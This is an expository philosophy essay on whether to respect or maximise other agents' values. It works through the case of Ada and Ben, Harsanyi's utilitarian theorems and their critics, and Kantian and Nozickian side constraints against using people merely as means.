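# Respecting other agents' values versus optimising them

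## What it means to respect, promote, share or tolerate someone's values

Moral philosophers disagree about what we owe to the things other people care about. Some think we should ensure that people get as much of what they care about as possible. Others think it is enough to leave people free to pursue it. Still others think we should adopt people's aims as our own, or merely put up with those aims. The dispute appears in utilitarian and Kantian ethics, liberal political theory, and work on love and friendship. It concerns agents in general, meaning anything that acts for ends of its own, such as a person, a group or possibly a machine.

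An ordinary family disagreement illustrates most of the differences between respecting, promoting, sharing and tolerating someone's values. Ada spends her evenings and her savings restoring old radios. Her brother Ben is sure she would be happier playing music. He has some money to spare, and he knows it would satisfy more desires if he gave it to strangers than if he spent it on Ada's radios. He can help with the radios, leave Ada alone, steer her towards music, or send the money to the strangers.

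These four courses of action reflect five ways of responding to what Ada values. Ben can *promote* the satisfaction of her values, along with everyone else's. He can *honour* her values by keeping his conduct towards her within the limits they set. He can also *share* them, *tolerate* them, or try to *revise* them. The responses do not match the actions one to one. If Ben leaves Ada alone, he may think the choice is hers, or he may think the hobby is a waste but have decided not to say so. If he helps her solder, he may have joined her project, or he may have worked out that helping her is the easiest way to satisfy someone's desire that evening. In the second case, he would leave as soon as someone needier asked for his help.

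### What Ada values and what is good for her

Ada has hundreds of preferences, which are rankings of one option over another. Her preference for one brand of solder expresses nothing deeper, but she values the radios. Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, describes valuing as a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards something that a person thinks bears on how her life is going. Values are steadier than mere preferences, and people plan around them. Ada keeps her evenings free for the radios, is delighted when a dead set begins to hum, sulks when a rare valve cracks, and thinks of the finished radios when she asks herself how the year went.

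Samuel Scheffler thinks she must also believe that restoring radios is worthwhile. On his account, valuing something for its own sake requires believing that it is good, being susceptible to emotions about it, seeing those emotions as fitting, and being disposed to treat it as a source of reasons. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that the belief is unnecessary. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. Rafael follows the players, minds when Germany lose, and sees nothing inappropriate in minding, but he would still say that football is not a worthy pursuit. One could reply that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament rather than football, but then his interest should fade when the tournament ends, and it need not.

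Kubala seems right about this, so someone's values are what she cares about and endorses on reflection, though what she endorses can be the caring itself. Ada doesn't have to think that old radios matter to anyone else. Ben can judge radio restoration entirely worthwhile without feeling drawn to it.

Ben's belief about the music is instead about Ada's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, argues that a person's welfare and her values are distinct, and his strongest evidence is self-sacrifice. If realising one's values were the same as benefiting, nobody could end up worse off overall by pursuing her values, except through weakness of will. Yet ordinary people do this. Parents, for example, provide things for their children that will do good, if ever, decades after the parents have died. Depression can also separate the two, because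 a depressed man may grant that an evening with friends would be better for him and ask why that should matter. Darwall thinks the man is mistaken but not incoherent, as he would be if "good for me" just meant "valuable as I see it".

Darwall proposes that what is good for Ada is whatever it makes sense to want for her, for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. This proposal is contentious, but the underlying distinction is less so. *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006), a response from a philosopher with a related theory, accepts that a life good for someone need not be the life she thinks good for her.

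Desire theorists tie the two more closely. They hold that a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what she wants, so Ben can be right about the music only if music satisfies some desire of Ada's. Derek Parfit challenged the simplest versions of this view by imagining a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving for itself every morning. An addict would satisfy an enormous number of desires, but it is hard to believe that this would make her life go well. More careful versions count only the desires a person would keep if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* challenges those with John Rawls's case of a brilliant, fully informed Harvard mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for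 her, others cannot, and argument rarely changes either side's mind.

Tiberius offers a compromise in which a person's welfare consists in fulfilling her own values, provided that they suit her emotionally, can be realised together, and seem to her to make her life go well. On that view, Ben is right only if music would let Ada fulfil more of what matters to her over time. A person can still value something that is bad for her, as in Tiberius's example of a person with anorexia, whose pursuit of thinness competes with her health and even her life.

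Something can also be good in itself, regardless of who wants it or whom it benefits. The serenity of a Vermeer is good in this way, but it is not good *for* the painting. Looking at the painting may be good for a visitor, but that is a separate fact. Welfare is special because it is good for someone. If we say only that it is good that Ada enjoys herself, we leave out that the enjoyment is good for *her*. This is an objection to G. E. Moore, who thought that "good for me" added nothing intelligible to plain "good", a challenge Thomas Hurka has recently revived.

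What Ada values, what is good for her, and what is valuable independently of her can all differ. Suppose she values finishing a 1930s set for a museum, even though the work is bad for her because it is emptying her savings and ruining her eyes. If Ben is right that she would flourish in an amateur string quartet, playing in one would be good for her even though she does not value it. The Haydn that the quartet plays may be beautiful whether or not Ada ever plays the viola.

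Ben might be right about Ada's welfare and still not be entitled to act on his view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can consistently hold a demanding view of which lives are good for people and accept a strict ban on interfering with them for their own good.

### Promoting

Promoting a value means acting so that there is as much of it in the world as possible. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if it brings about at least as much good, impartially judged, as any alternative. They disagree about what is good. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference utilitarians take it to be the total satisfaction of preferences. Other consequentialists add beauty, knowledge or freedom, and a few include the fulfilment of rights.

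Most of them also aggregate, combining gains and losses to different people into one overall ranking. Suppose Ben's money could satisfy either one desire of strength 10 for Ada or one desire of strength 1 for each of forty strangers. The strangers' total is 40, so a preference utilitarian would send them the money. If Ada's desire were of strength 50, she would get it and the forty strangers would go without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* calls the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misleading because the size of the sum matters, not the number of people who gain. The strengths in this example are invented, and philosophers have no agreed method for comparing the strength of Ada's desire with a stranger's.

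This sum doesn't include the fact that Ada is Ben's sister. Philosophers call the aim behind the sum *agent-neutral* because it is the same for everyone. An *agent-relative* aim refers to the person who has it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, someone has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If the reason is that the call would make *someone* happy, it is agent-neutral, and phoning a stranger who would enjoy the call as much would do equally well. If it matters that the call would make *the caller's own friend* happy, the reason is agent-relative. An agent-relative aim need not be selfish or unique to one person. Everyone can have the aim of looking after their own sister, though this means a different sister for different people.

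Promotion also takes different forms depending on what is promoted. If Ben wants to promote Ada's welfare, he pays for viola lessons, but if he wants to satisfy her preferences, he buys valves. Darwall finds this tension within the utilitarian tradition. Francis Hutcheson, who gave an early English formulation of the greatest-happiness principle, based it on universal benevolence. But caring equally about everyone leads to equal concern for their welfare, which is different from giving equal weight to their preferences. Darwall suggests that the preference version rests more sensibly on a principle of equal respect. If he is right, a maximising view can also be based on respect.

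### One lie to prevent five

Those opponents usually have in mind honouring a value, which means acting in accordance with it oneself, even when breaching it once would produce more of it overall. Suppose that five of Ada's friends are each about to tell her a lie, and that Ben can stop all five only by telling her one himself. The lies are equally serious and have no other effects. Ben will lie if he promotes honesty, because Ada will then hear one lie instead of five. If he honours honesty, he will tell the truth and accept that she hears all five.

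The first Ben has the agent-neutral aim that there be as few lies as possible. The second has the agent-relative aim "that I do not lie". Strictly, the second Ben's aim must refer to the present as well as to himself. Otherwise, he would have to lie today to achieve it whenever that was the only way to keep himself from lying five times next week, and most people who refuse the first bargain would refuse this one too.

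In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit (2000) illustrates the same contrast with two pacifists. One holds that people should be non-violent in their own conduct, even if more violence results. The other wants as little violence as possible, and would fight a war to end all wars if necessary. In practice they often agree. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell, for example, both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

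Consequentialists find honouring puzzling, because if lying is bad, surely fewer lies are better than more. A defender of honouring can answer that the reason not to lie is a side constraint, a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than a further goal to be weighed. Alternatively, the defender can say that each person should minimise his own present lying, at the risk of sounding more concerned with his own innocence than with Ada. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues that honouring in effect always amounts to promoting an agent-relative good of this kind. Some philosophers stretch the word "consequentialism" to cover the promotion of such goods. Pettit reserves it for the promotion of agent-neutral goods, and "impartially judged" in the definition also means agent-neutral.

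It is harder to say what Ben honours in the case of Ada's values than in the case of honesty, since honouring her love of radios can hardly oblige him to restore radios himself. He honours her standing to live by her own values, so he does not trick, bully or sabotage her, even where a trick would leave her with more working radios. Darwall describes respect in similar terms: someone may rightly think a friend's habits unhealthy and still see respect as a reason against putting undue pressure on her to change. Darwall also gives the example of a parent whose toddler refuses broccoli. The refusal may matter only as a sign of how unpleasant the broccoli will be for the child. Once the child has grown into a competent agent, his will counts in its own right, and a parent who still attends only to his good is guilty of paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for that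 person's own good.

### Joining in, putting up with it, changing her mind

Honouring requires Ben to keep out of Ada's way, which he could do without helping with the radios. If he shares her end, he treats the fact that she has chosen it as a reason to pursue it himself. For example, he spends a Saturday at a flea market looking for a valve to fit a radio he thinks is hideous. He need not believe that the radio will do her good, and he would not give up the search if he learned that a stranger wanted a valve slightly more. Philosophers of love have discussed this kind of attitude. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, name Kyla Ebels-Duggan among the theorists who separate love from seeking the other's good. They also describe J. David Velleman's view that love resembles Kantian respect and is an attitude towards the person that does not aim at a result.

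To tolerate something is to object to it and choose not to interfere when you could. Ben tolerates Ada's radio hobby if he thinks it is a mistake and owns the garage she uses for it, but leaves the door unlocked. If he did not mind the hobby, he would be indifferent to it, and if he objected but could do nothing about it, he would be resigned to it.

Promoting, honouring, sharing and tolerating all take Ada's values as they are, while revising them means trying to change what she cares about. Tiberius gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but has no talent for it. A friend might appeal to values Jane already has by helping her find another art or see what is creative in something she already does well. Ben might do the same if Ada loves the sound of a radio, but if she loves the wiring, he is asking her to become a somewhat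 different person. The means of revising someone's values range from advice to withdrawing support to outright force, and Tiberius holds that intrusive means need a stronger justification.

### Where the positions part

Everyone in this debate thinks Ada's values count for something. They disagree about whether the desires of forty strangers can outweigh hers and, if so, whether Ben may only withhold his own money or may also sell her radios for the strangers' benefit. They also disagree about respect itself. If respect is a good thing, perhaps Ben should wrong Ada once to stop five other people from wronging her, or perhaps someone who reasons that way misunderstands respect.

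Philosophers also disagree about which values have a claim on other people. They disagree about whether Ben owes Ada the same when her passion is for radios, when it is for counting grass and when it rests on a factual mistake. They also disagree about when he may steer her, and whether getting her to want something cheaper would count as a success. If the two of them inherit a house with one spare room, and she wants a workshop there while he wants a piano, they need some way to settle the matter. What each would be left with if they never agreed may affect which settlements either will accept. All of this assumes that Ben can tell roughly what Ada cares about, which is reasonable for a sister but much less safe for an agent whose mind is very unlike his own.

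## The case for satisfying everyone's values as fully as possible

If Ben sends his money to the forty strangers as a preference utilitarian, he need not think he has slighted Ada, because he gave her desire for the radios its full weight, as he did everyone else's. On this view, taking people's preferences seriously means counting them equally. Its best-known defenders are the economist John Harsanyi, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare and, in his earlier work, Peter Singer, who later came to think that what matters is pleasure and suffering. Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted essays by Harsanyi and Hare to present the utilitarian side in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection mostly critical of utilitarianism.

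### Letting each person judge

Harsanyi's essay rests on the principle that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He called this *preference autonomy* and used it against two older kinds of utilitarian. Hedonists measured everything by pleasure and pain, but someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and someone working on a problem wants to solve it, not just to feel as if he had. G. E. Moore measured everything by the intrinsic worth of states of mind, such as the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi replied that people clearly want other things too, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they shouldn't. If he is right, Haydn's music is not inherently worth more than the radios, and it counts to the extent that somebody wants to play it or hear it.

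In Harsanyi's view, Ben should satisfy people's *true* preferences rather than their every whim. People's *manifest* preferences show in their behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, bad reasoning or a passing mood. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. If Ada orders a valve that won't fit her radio, her true preference is for one that fits, and Ben can correct her by her own standards. Harsanyi also left sadism, envy and malice out of the total. His test does not yet explain why Ben shouldn't raise the total by getting Ada to want something cheaper.

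Hare reached a similar view from the meaning of moral words. He argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement prescribes the same thing for every situation of that kind, whatever his own position in it. Making a moral judgement therefore requires asking what one would want in each affected person's place, with that person's preferences instead of one's own. Hare borrowed C. I. Lewis's device of imagining that one will occupy all the positions, in random order. Singer argued in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that nobody who thinks ethically can give his own interests extra weight just because they are his.

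Hare classed ideals as a kind of desire and gave them no special treatment. In his view, someone making a moral decision sets his own ideals aside while judging, but as one of the people affected, he also counts them just as he would anyone else's. Hare accepted the grim implication that a fanatic's ideal could prevail if the fanatic held it intensely enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, though he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires that strong.

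Hare wanted people to live by simple principles and to calculate mainly when choosing those principles. Harsanyi also favoured rules. He held that an act is right if it conforms to the rule that would do most for people's preferences if everyone followed it. In his example, 1,000 voters favour an important measure and 800 will turn out against it. If each supporter votes only when he expects his own vote to be decisive, most will stay at home and the measure will fail. If they must all follow the same rule, they will all vote and it will pass. He defended promise-keeping in a similar way, because people could hardly plan around promises that lapsed whenever breaking them did slightly more good.

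Harsanyi concluded that people get more of what they want in a society with firm rights and obligations. If Ben followed Harsanyi, he would leave Ada's radios alone, even if selling them for the strangers' benefit would raise the total a little. He could also spend an evening at the piano with a clear conscience, because people value choosing for themselves, and that counts towards the total too. But Ada's protection would still depend on the good that such protections do overall, and believers in side constraints think it shouldn't.

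### Why add?

Even if Ben counts everyone equally, he still has to choose how to combine their satisfactions. He could add them up, or he could look only at whoever is worst off. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took adding for granted, and Harsanyi was the first to give a compelling argument for it. His 1955 aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which are options with several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. It has three premises.

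The first is that each individual ranks lotteries rationally, which comes to four conditions:

- **Completeness:** she can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third thing.
- **Continuity:** she treats nothing as infinitely better or worse than anything else, so for any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.

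Someone who would not accept even a tiny risk to her faith for any worldly gain breaks the last condition. Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, multiplied it by the outcome's probability and added up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s, and economists call the numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

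The second premise is that the social ranking, an impartial judge's view of which options are better overall, meets the same four conditions. The third, the Pareto condition, is that two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, and that one is better than the other if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with fruit, but birthday presents work as well. Suppose an aunt, the impartial judge, is choosing presents for Ada and Ben. Both would most like a trip to Vienna and least like to get nothing, so on each one's personal scale nothing is 0 and the trip is 1. Ada is indifferent between a rare valve and a 60% chance of the trip, so the valve is 0.6 on her scale. Ben is indifferent between a metronome and a 50% chance of the trip, so the metronome is 0.5 on his. On the aunt's own scale, 0 means that neither gets anything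 and 1 means that both go to Vienna. Let *w* be the value she places on sending only Ada, and *v* the value she places on sending only Ben.

1. Giving Ada the valve and Ben nothing must be worth 0.6*w* to the aunt. Ada is indifferent between the valve and a 60% chance of the trip, and Ben gets nothing in either case, so by the Pareto condition the two options are equally good.
2. By the same reasoning, giving Ben the metronome and Ada nothing is worth 0.5*v*.
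3. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads means that both get their presents (the valve and the metronome) and tails means that neither does. In the other, heads means that only Ada gets hers and tails means that only Ben does. Each of them has a 50% chance of a present in either toss, so both are indifferent, and the tosses are equally good.
4. Let *x* be the value of giving both presents. The first toss is worth half of *x*, and the second is worth half of 0.6*w* plus half of 0.5*v*. So *x* = 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*.

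The aunt has to value the two presents by adding Ada's utility and Ben's utility, each multiplied by a weight. With more people the formula is *W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, where *W* is social utility, each *U* is one person's utility and each *a* is that person's weight. She has to add the utilities because of the third step. The Pareto condition makes her indifferent to whether good things happen together or separately, as long as each person's chances stay the same, and probabilities already combine by addition.

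The proof assumes that any outcome for Ada can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi did not state this assumption at first, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless because moral theories can consider merely possible cases. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

The weights are a bigger problem, because an aunt who valued Ada's trip at 0.9 and Ben's at 0.1 would break none of the conditions. Harsanyi therefore added a fourth premise, symmetry, which requires the social ranking to treat everyone's utilities alike. But Ada's utilities run from 0 to 1 because someone chose to score her worst present 0 and her best 1, and applying the same rule to arbitrary numbers doesn't ensure that people are treated alike. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare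 Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of the numbers is itself meaningful.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from the impartiality principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Swapping Ada's level with Ben's must then leave total utility unchanged, which is possible only if the same rule turns welfare into utility for both of them, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. The principle is attractive, but applying it requires knowing when Ada and Ben are equally well off.

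### Not knowing who one will be

Two years earlier, Harsanyi had published a separate argument that derives equal weights from equal chances. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a badly paid official is expressing a personal preference. Harsanyi thought he would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he were equally likely to end up in any position in either society. With *n* positions, each has a probability of 1/*n*, so if he is rational he picks the society with the highest expected utility, (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average utility of its members. When the number of people is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

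The chooser must imagine having other people's tastes as well as their incomes, so in Ada's place he wants valves. In Harsanyi's example, someone who hates seafood would badly misjudge a fish lover's dinner if he imagined eating it with his own tastes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk turn this requirement into a formal premise, the Principle of Acceptance, which they regard as expressing respect for each person's perspective.

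John Rawls made a similar device famous but drew a very different conclusion from it. Suppose one arrangement gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 0, and another gives each of them 5. The averages are 6 and 5, so Harsanyi's chooser takes the first. Rawls's choosers have no probabilities to use and make the worst position as good as possible, so they take the second. Harsanyi called that rule highly irrational, and it looks odd as a general policy, since it would forbid any gamble with a slightly worse worst case, however large the likely gain. But one can reject Rawls's rule and still doubt that Harsanyi's chooser is in the right position to judge. He accepts a one-in-three risk of 0 in return for a two-in-three chance of 9, but the person who ends up with 0 gets nothing in return. Many critics think Harsanyi's approach therefore ignores the separateness of persons.

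### Music or prayer

Both of Harsanyi's arguments require a way to compare one person's gains with another's. Suppose Carla, Dev and Esther share a house with one spare room. Carla and Dev would each gain 4 from a music room, and Esther would gain 10 from a prayer room. None of them would gain anything from the other room.

| | Carla | Dev | Esther | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music room, raw numbers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
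| Prayer room, raw numbers | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Music room, each scale reset to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Prayer room, each scale reset to 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the raw numbers puts the prayer room first, but adding up the reset numbers puts the music room first. Each housemate would still choose the same room and accept the same gambles as before, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number does not change how she ranks lotteries. So the housemates cannot find out which totals are right by watching each other's choices.

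Resetting the scales amounts to a moral decision that the gap between each person's best and worst options matters equally. With only two options, this is the same as a majority vote, and it ignores the possibility that Esther's life revolves around prayer while Carla and Dev would merely enjoy some music. The result also depends on which options the scales include. Suppose Carla and Dev would each gain 16 from a rooftop studio that none of the three can afford, and Esther would gain nothing. If the studio sets the top of Carla and Dev's scales, the music room is worth only 0.25 to each of them, and the prayer room now wins by 1 to 0.5. It is hard to believe that an option they cannot afford should change how they use the spare room.

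The raw totals avoid this only if 4 and 10 were already on a common scale. Harsanyi thought that people construct such a scale by imaginative empathy. Carla imagines having Esther's upbringing, faith and temperament, and asks how much the prayer room would then matter to her. She has to assume that Esther's basic reactions are much like her own once she has allowed for such differences. No observation can confirm this directly. Harsanyi replied that we make the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings, so it is illogical to reject it only when we compare how much things matter to them.

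This seems a good answer to someone who thinks comparisons between people are meaningless. It helps less with the housemates, since the raw totals favour the other option if Esther's gain is 7 instead of 10, and empathy may not be that precise. Harsanyi admitted that such estimates can be quite wrong, but he thought people had to make them, as when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most.

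Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, tries to find a firmer unit in the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. If each such increase counts the same for everyone, we can use it to compare different people's gains. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, a more sensitive person then gains more from the same improvement in circumstances. The unit also measures only happiness, and Esther may want the prayer room for reasons that have little to do with being happy.

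Harsanyi's fallback argument was that even if comparisons between people had no factual basis, anyone who met his conditions would have to act as if making such comparisons. If the housemates choose the music room and their ranking meets the conditions, their choice implies weights that make Carla's and Dev's gains together worth at least as much as Esther's, even if they never write the weights down.

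### Tossing a coin for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's conditions leave no room for fair chances. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ida and Jon, who would benefit from it equally. The doctor can give it to Ida or toss a coin. The toss seems better, because it gives Jon what Diamond called a "fair shake". But one patient gets the kidney in either case, so the total benefit is the same. Even without adding up benefits, the independence condition implies that the toss is no better, because if giving the kidney to Ida is exactly as good as giving it to Jon, a gamble between the two can't be better than either. Choosing from ignorance doesn't favour the toss either, since someone with an equal chance of being Ida or Jon has a 50% chance of the kidney whether or not the doctor tosses.

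The best reply is that Diamond leaves too much out of his description of the outcomes. Losing a fair toss is different from losing to favouritism, and if Jon objects to favouritism, losing that way satisfies his preferences less, even if he never finds out. Hare held that cheating people harms them even when they don't know about it, because they want not to be cheated. Once the description includes how the doctor chose, the toss has the higher total preference satisfaction, and we can keep Harsanyi's conditions.

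The defender can also ask what the doctor should do after the coin has come up for Ida. If a toss is better than simply giving her the kidney, the doctor seems to have a reason to keep tossing. The obvious answer is that Jon has already had his chance, but giving that answer means distinguishing outcomes by their history, as the defender recommended.

*Fairness and risk attitudes* leaves open whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes to fit Diamond's judgement without contradiction. One difficulty is that the theorem combines outcomes and probabilities freely, but "Jon loses a fair toss" cannot be the certain result of a choice made without a toss. Another is that if Jon doesn't care how the doctor chooses, a preference utilitarian has nothing to add to the total on his behalf and must deny that the toss would be any better. Anyone who thinks Jon is owed a fair chance whether or not he cares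 will reject this.

### What the numbers measure

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not established utilitarianism, and John Weymark later formalised the objection. Ada's 0.6 for the valve describes which gambles she would accept, but utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go. Harsanyi never showed that numbers like Ada's measure that.

Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities are about 2.24 each, or 4.47 in total. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is about 3.16. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but total utility is higher under the equal division. All of Harsanyi's conditions hold, but the resulting view is prioritarianism, on which a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

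One way to close the gap is to argue that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. Utility would then increase at a constant rate with welfare. But this also implies that a person with a decent life should be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double her welfare or reduce it to zero, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge is implausible at first sight.

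Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a better reply by questioning whether the gap exists. She imagines a team storing cube-shaped packages. They can see which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves suggests that talk of how *much* better one life is than another was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi made a vague notion precise rather than confusing utility with another quantity that everyone already understood, and adding utilities is correct under his definition. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that two other defenders of Harsanyi, John Broome and Mathias Risse, had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and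 Sen had overlooked, but he did not think their proposal succeeded.

Greaves's reply clears Harsanyi of a mistake, but a prioritarian can accept it and make the notion precise in another way. Harsanyi and the prioritarian would then describe the same ranking of outcomes in different words. The dispute also affects preference utilitarians, even though they count preferences and not welfare, because they still have to say how strong a preference is, and Harsanyi's measure is again the risks a person would run. Someone who risks her life to escape a despotic government and get a university education plainly wants it very much, but a more timid person might want it just as much and stay at home.

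Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem matters even if Sen is right, because it links how we should treat risk to how we should treat inequality. In the square-root example, a person does better to keep 5 units of welfare than to toss a coin for 10 or nothing. For the same reason, it is better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other to have nothing. So if Ben thinks Ada would be right to play safe with her own life, he should favour whichever of the strangers is worst off, and to the same degree.

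## The case for respect as a limit on what may be done to people

Harsanyi's rules forbid Ben to sell Ada's radios behind her back and send the money to the forty strangers, but only because people get more of what they want in a society with firm property rights. Many philosophers agree that the sale would be wrong but reject this explanation. They think Ada has authority over her own life, including what happens to her radios, so Ben would wrong her by taking that decision away even if the sale did more good than harm.

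### Using people

Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that rational beings, whom he called persons, are ends in themselves, while things have worth only as means to what somebody wants. His formula of humanity is that we should use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means the rational capacity to set and pursue ends, so the formula would cover a rational being of any species.

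Kant thought that treating Ada as an end means, above all, that her existence limits what other people may do in pursuit of their own aims. She can't be an end in the usual sense of something to bring about, like the next radio she finishes, because she already exists. Kant also derived a less strict duty to help her pursue her own aims.

The formula forbids using people *merely* as means, so a customer may still use a waiter to get dinner. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. Kant wrote that the lender cannot possibly agree to this. He thought attacks on people's freedom and property broke the formula even more clearly, and selling Ada's radios would be one.

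It is hard to say in what sense the lender cannot agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* sets out several proposals, all with awkward results. Onora O'Neill proposes that people cannot consent to something if refusing would not stop it. This covers the lender, who doesn't know what there is to refuse, and a mugger's victim, who loses her wallet whatever she says. But it also covers a collapsed jogger, who can't refuse resuscitation, though the passer-by who gives it does nothing wrong.

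Another proposed test is whether the person being used could rationally share the user's immediate aim, given their own aims. The lender can't, because he needs the money for his rent, while the jogger presumably can. But a tennis player who wants to be the year's sole champion can't share her opponent's aim of winning the same title, and her opponent doesn't wrong her by playing to win. A third proposal requires actual consent, but then it would be wrong to stand behind a taller stranger to keep the sun out of your eyes unless he had consented.

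The stranger has no right to decide who stands in his shadow, and the tennis player has no right to the title. But the lender has a right to decide who gets his money, and Ada has a right to decide what happens to her radios. So we probably have to say what people have a right to decide before we can say what it is to use someone "merely as means". That makes the formula less useful for discovering people's rights, though it still describes what is wrong with violating them.

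This limit matters most when using someone would do a great deal of good. Kantians hold that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. They can accept her giving five patients a drug that could have saved a sixth instead, because she would do the same if the sixth weren't there, whereas the transplant plan depends on the visitor's body. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that choices like the transplant are especially hard to justify because, besides doing harm, they presume that the victim is available for one's purposes.

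### Whose loss, whose gain

In the 1970s John Rawls and Robert Nozick turned this idea into an objection to utilitarianism. When Ada goes to the dentist, she accepts an unpleasant hour to spare herself worse pain later. Rawls thought utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were parts of one large person. He concluded in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

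Nozick agreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that no social entity makes a sacrifice for its own later good. There are only different people, and using one for the others "uses him and benefits the others". Rawls inferred that the right principles are those that people with different ends would agree to in suitable circumstances, while Nozick inferred that everyone has rights, which are side constraints on what others may do. On Nozick's view, Ben may not take the radios to help the strangers, or even to prevent several worse thefts. Nozick appealed to Kant for support, though Taylor's *A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership* contrasts him with Rawls, who explained his own debt to Kant in great detail.

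The argument from separateness to side constraints has roughly these steps:

1. It makes sense for Ada to bear a cost for the sake of a larger benefit because she is the one who gets the benefit.
2. If Ada bears the cost and the strangers get the benefit, she loses something and gets nothing back.
3. So the fact that the strangers gain more than Ada loses doesn't by itself justify making her bear the loss.
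4. Ada has ends of her own and only one life in which to pursue them. Anyone who makes her bear the loss without her consent treats her as a resource for other people's ends.
5. It is wrong to treat a person that way, however much others gain.
6. So it is wrong to make Ada bear a loss without her consent just because others would gain more.

A utilitarian can reject the first step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out, she may think it always makes sense to accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one, no matter who bears either. The dentist example is then a case where the same person bears both. Her reasoning doesn't start from how one person weighs harms within a life, so she hasn't mistaken society for a big person. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rest on that mistake either, although it does require the social ranking to meet the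 same conditions of rationality that individuals meet.

The first three steps also address only Ben's reason for selling Ada's radios. If we can't balance the strangers' gains against her loss, then the size of their gains gives him no reason to sell. For selling to be wrong, he must also have a reason to leave the radios alone. The fourth and fifth steps supply one only if Ada's having her own ends gives her a claim against other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Nozick offers suggestive material for that idea but no compelling case.

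### Paintings and people

Utilitarians have also replied that they value each person separately. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) imagine Connie, a consequentialist who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. If she is as indifferent about whom to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens, she is wrongly treating them as containers for well-being. But a utilitarian can say that each person's well-being is a distinct good, so Connie should feel torn and should regret, for that person's sake, the death of the one she doesn't save. Similarly, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others, yet treasure all six and miss the one he burned.

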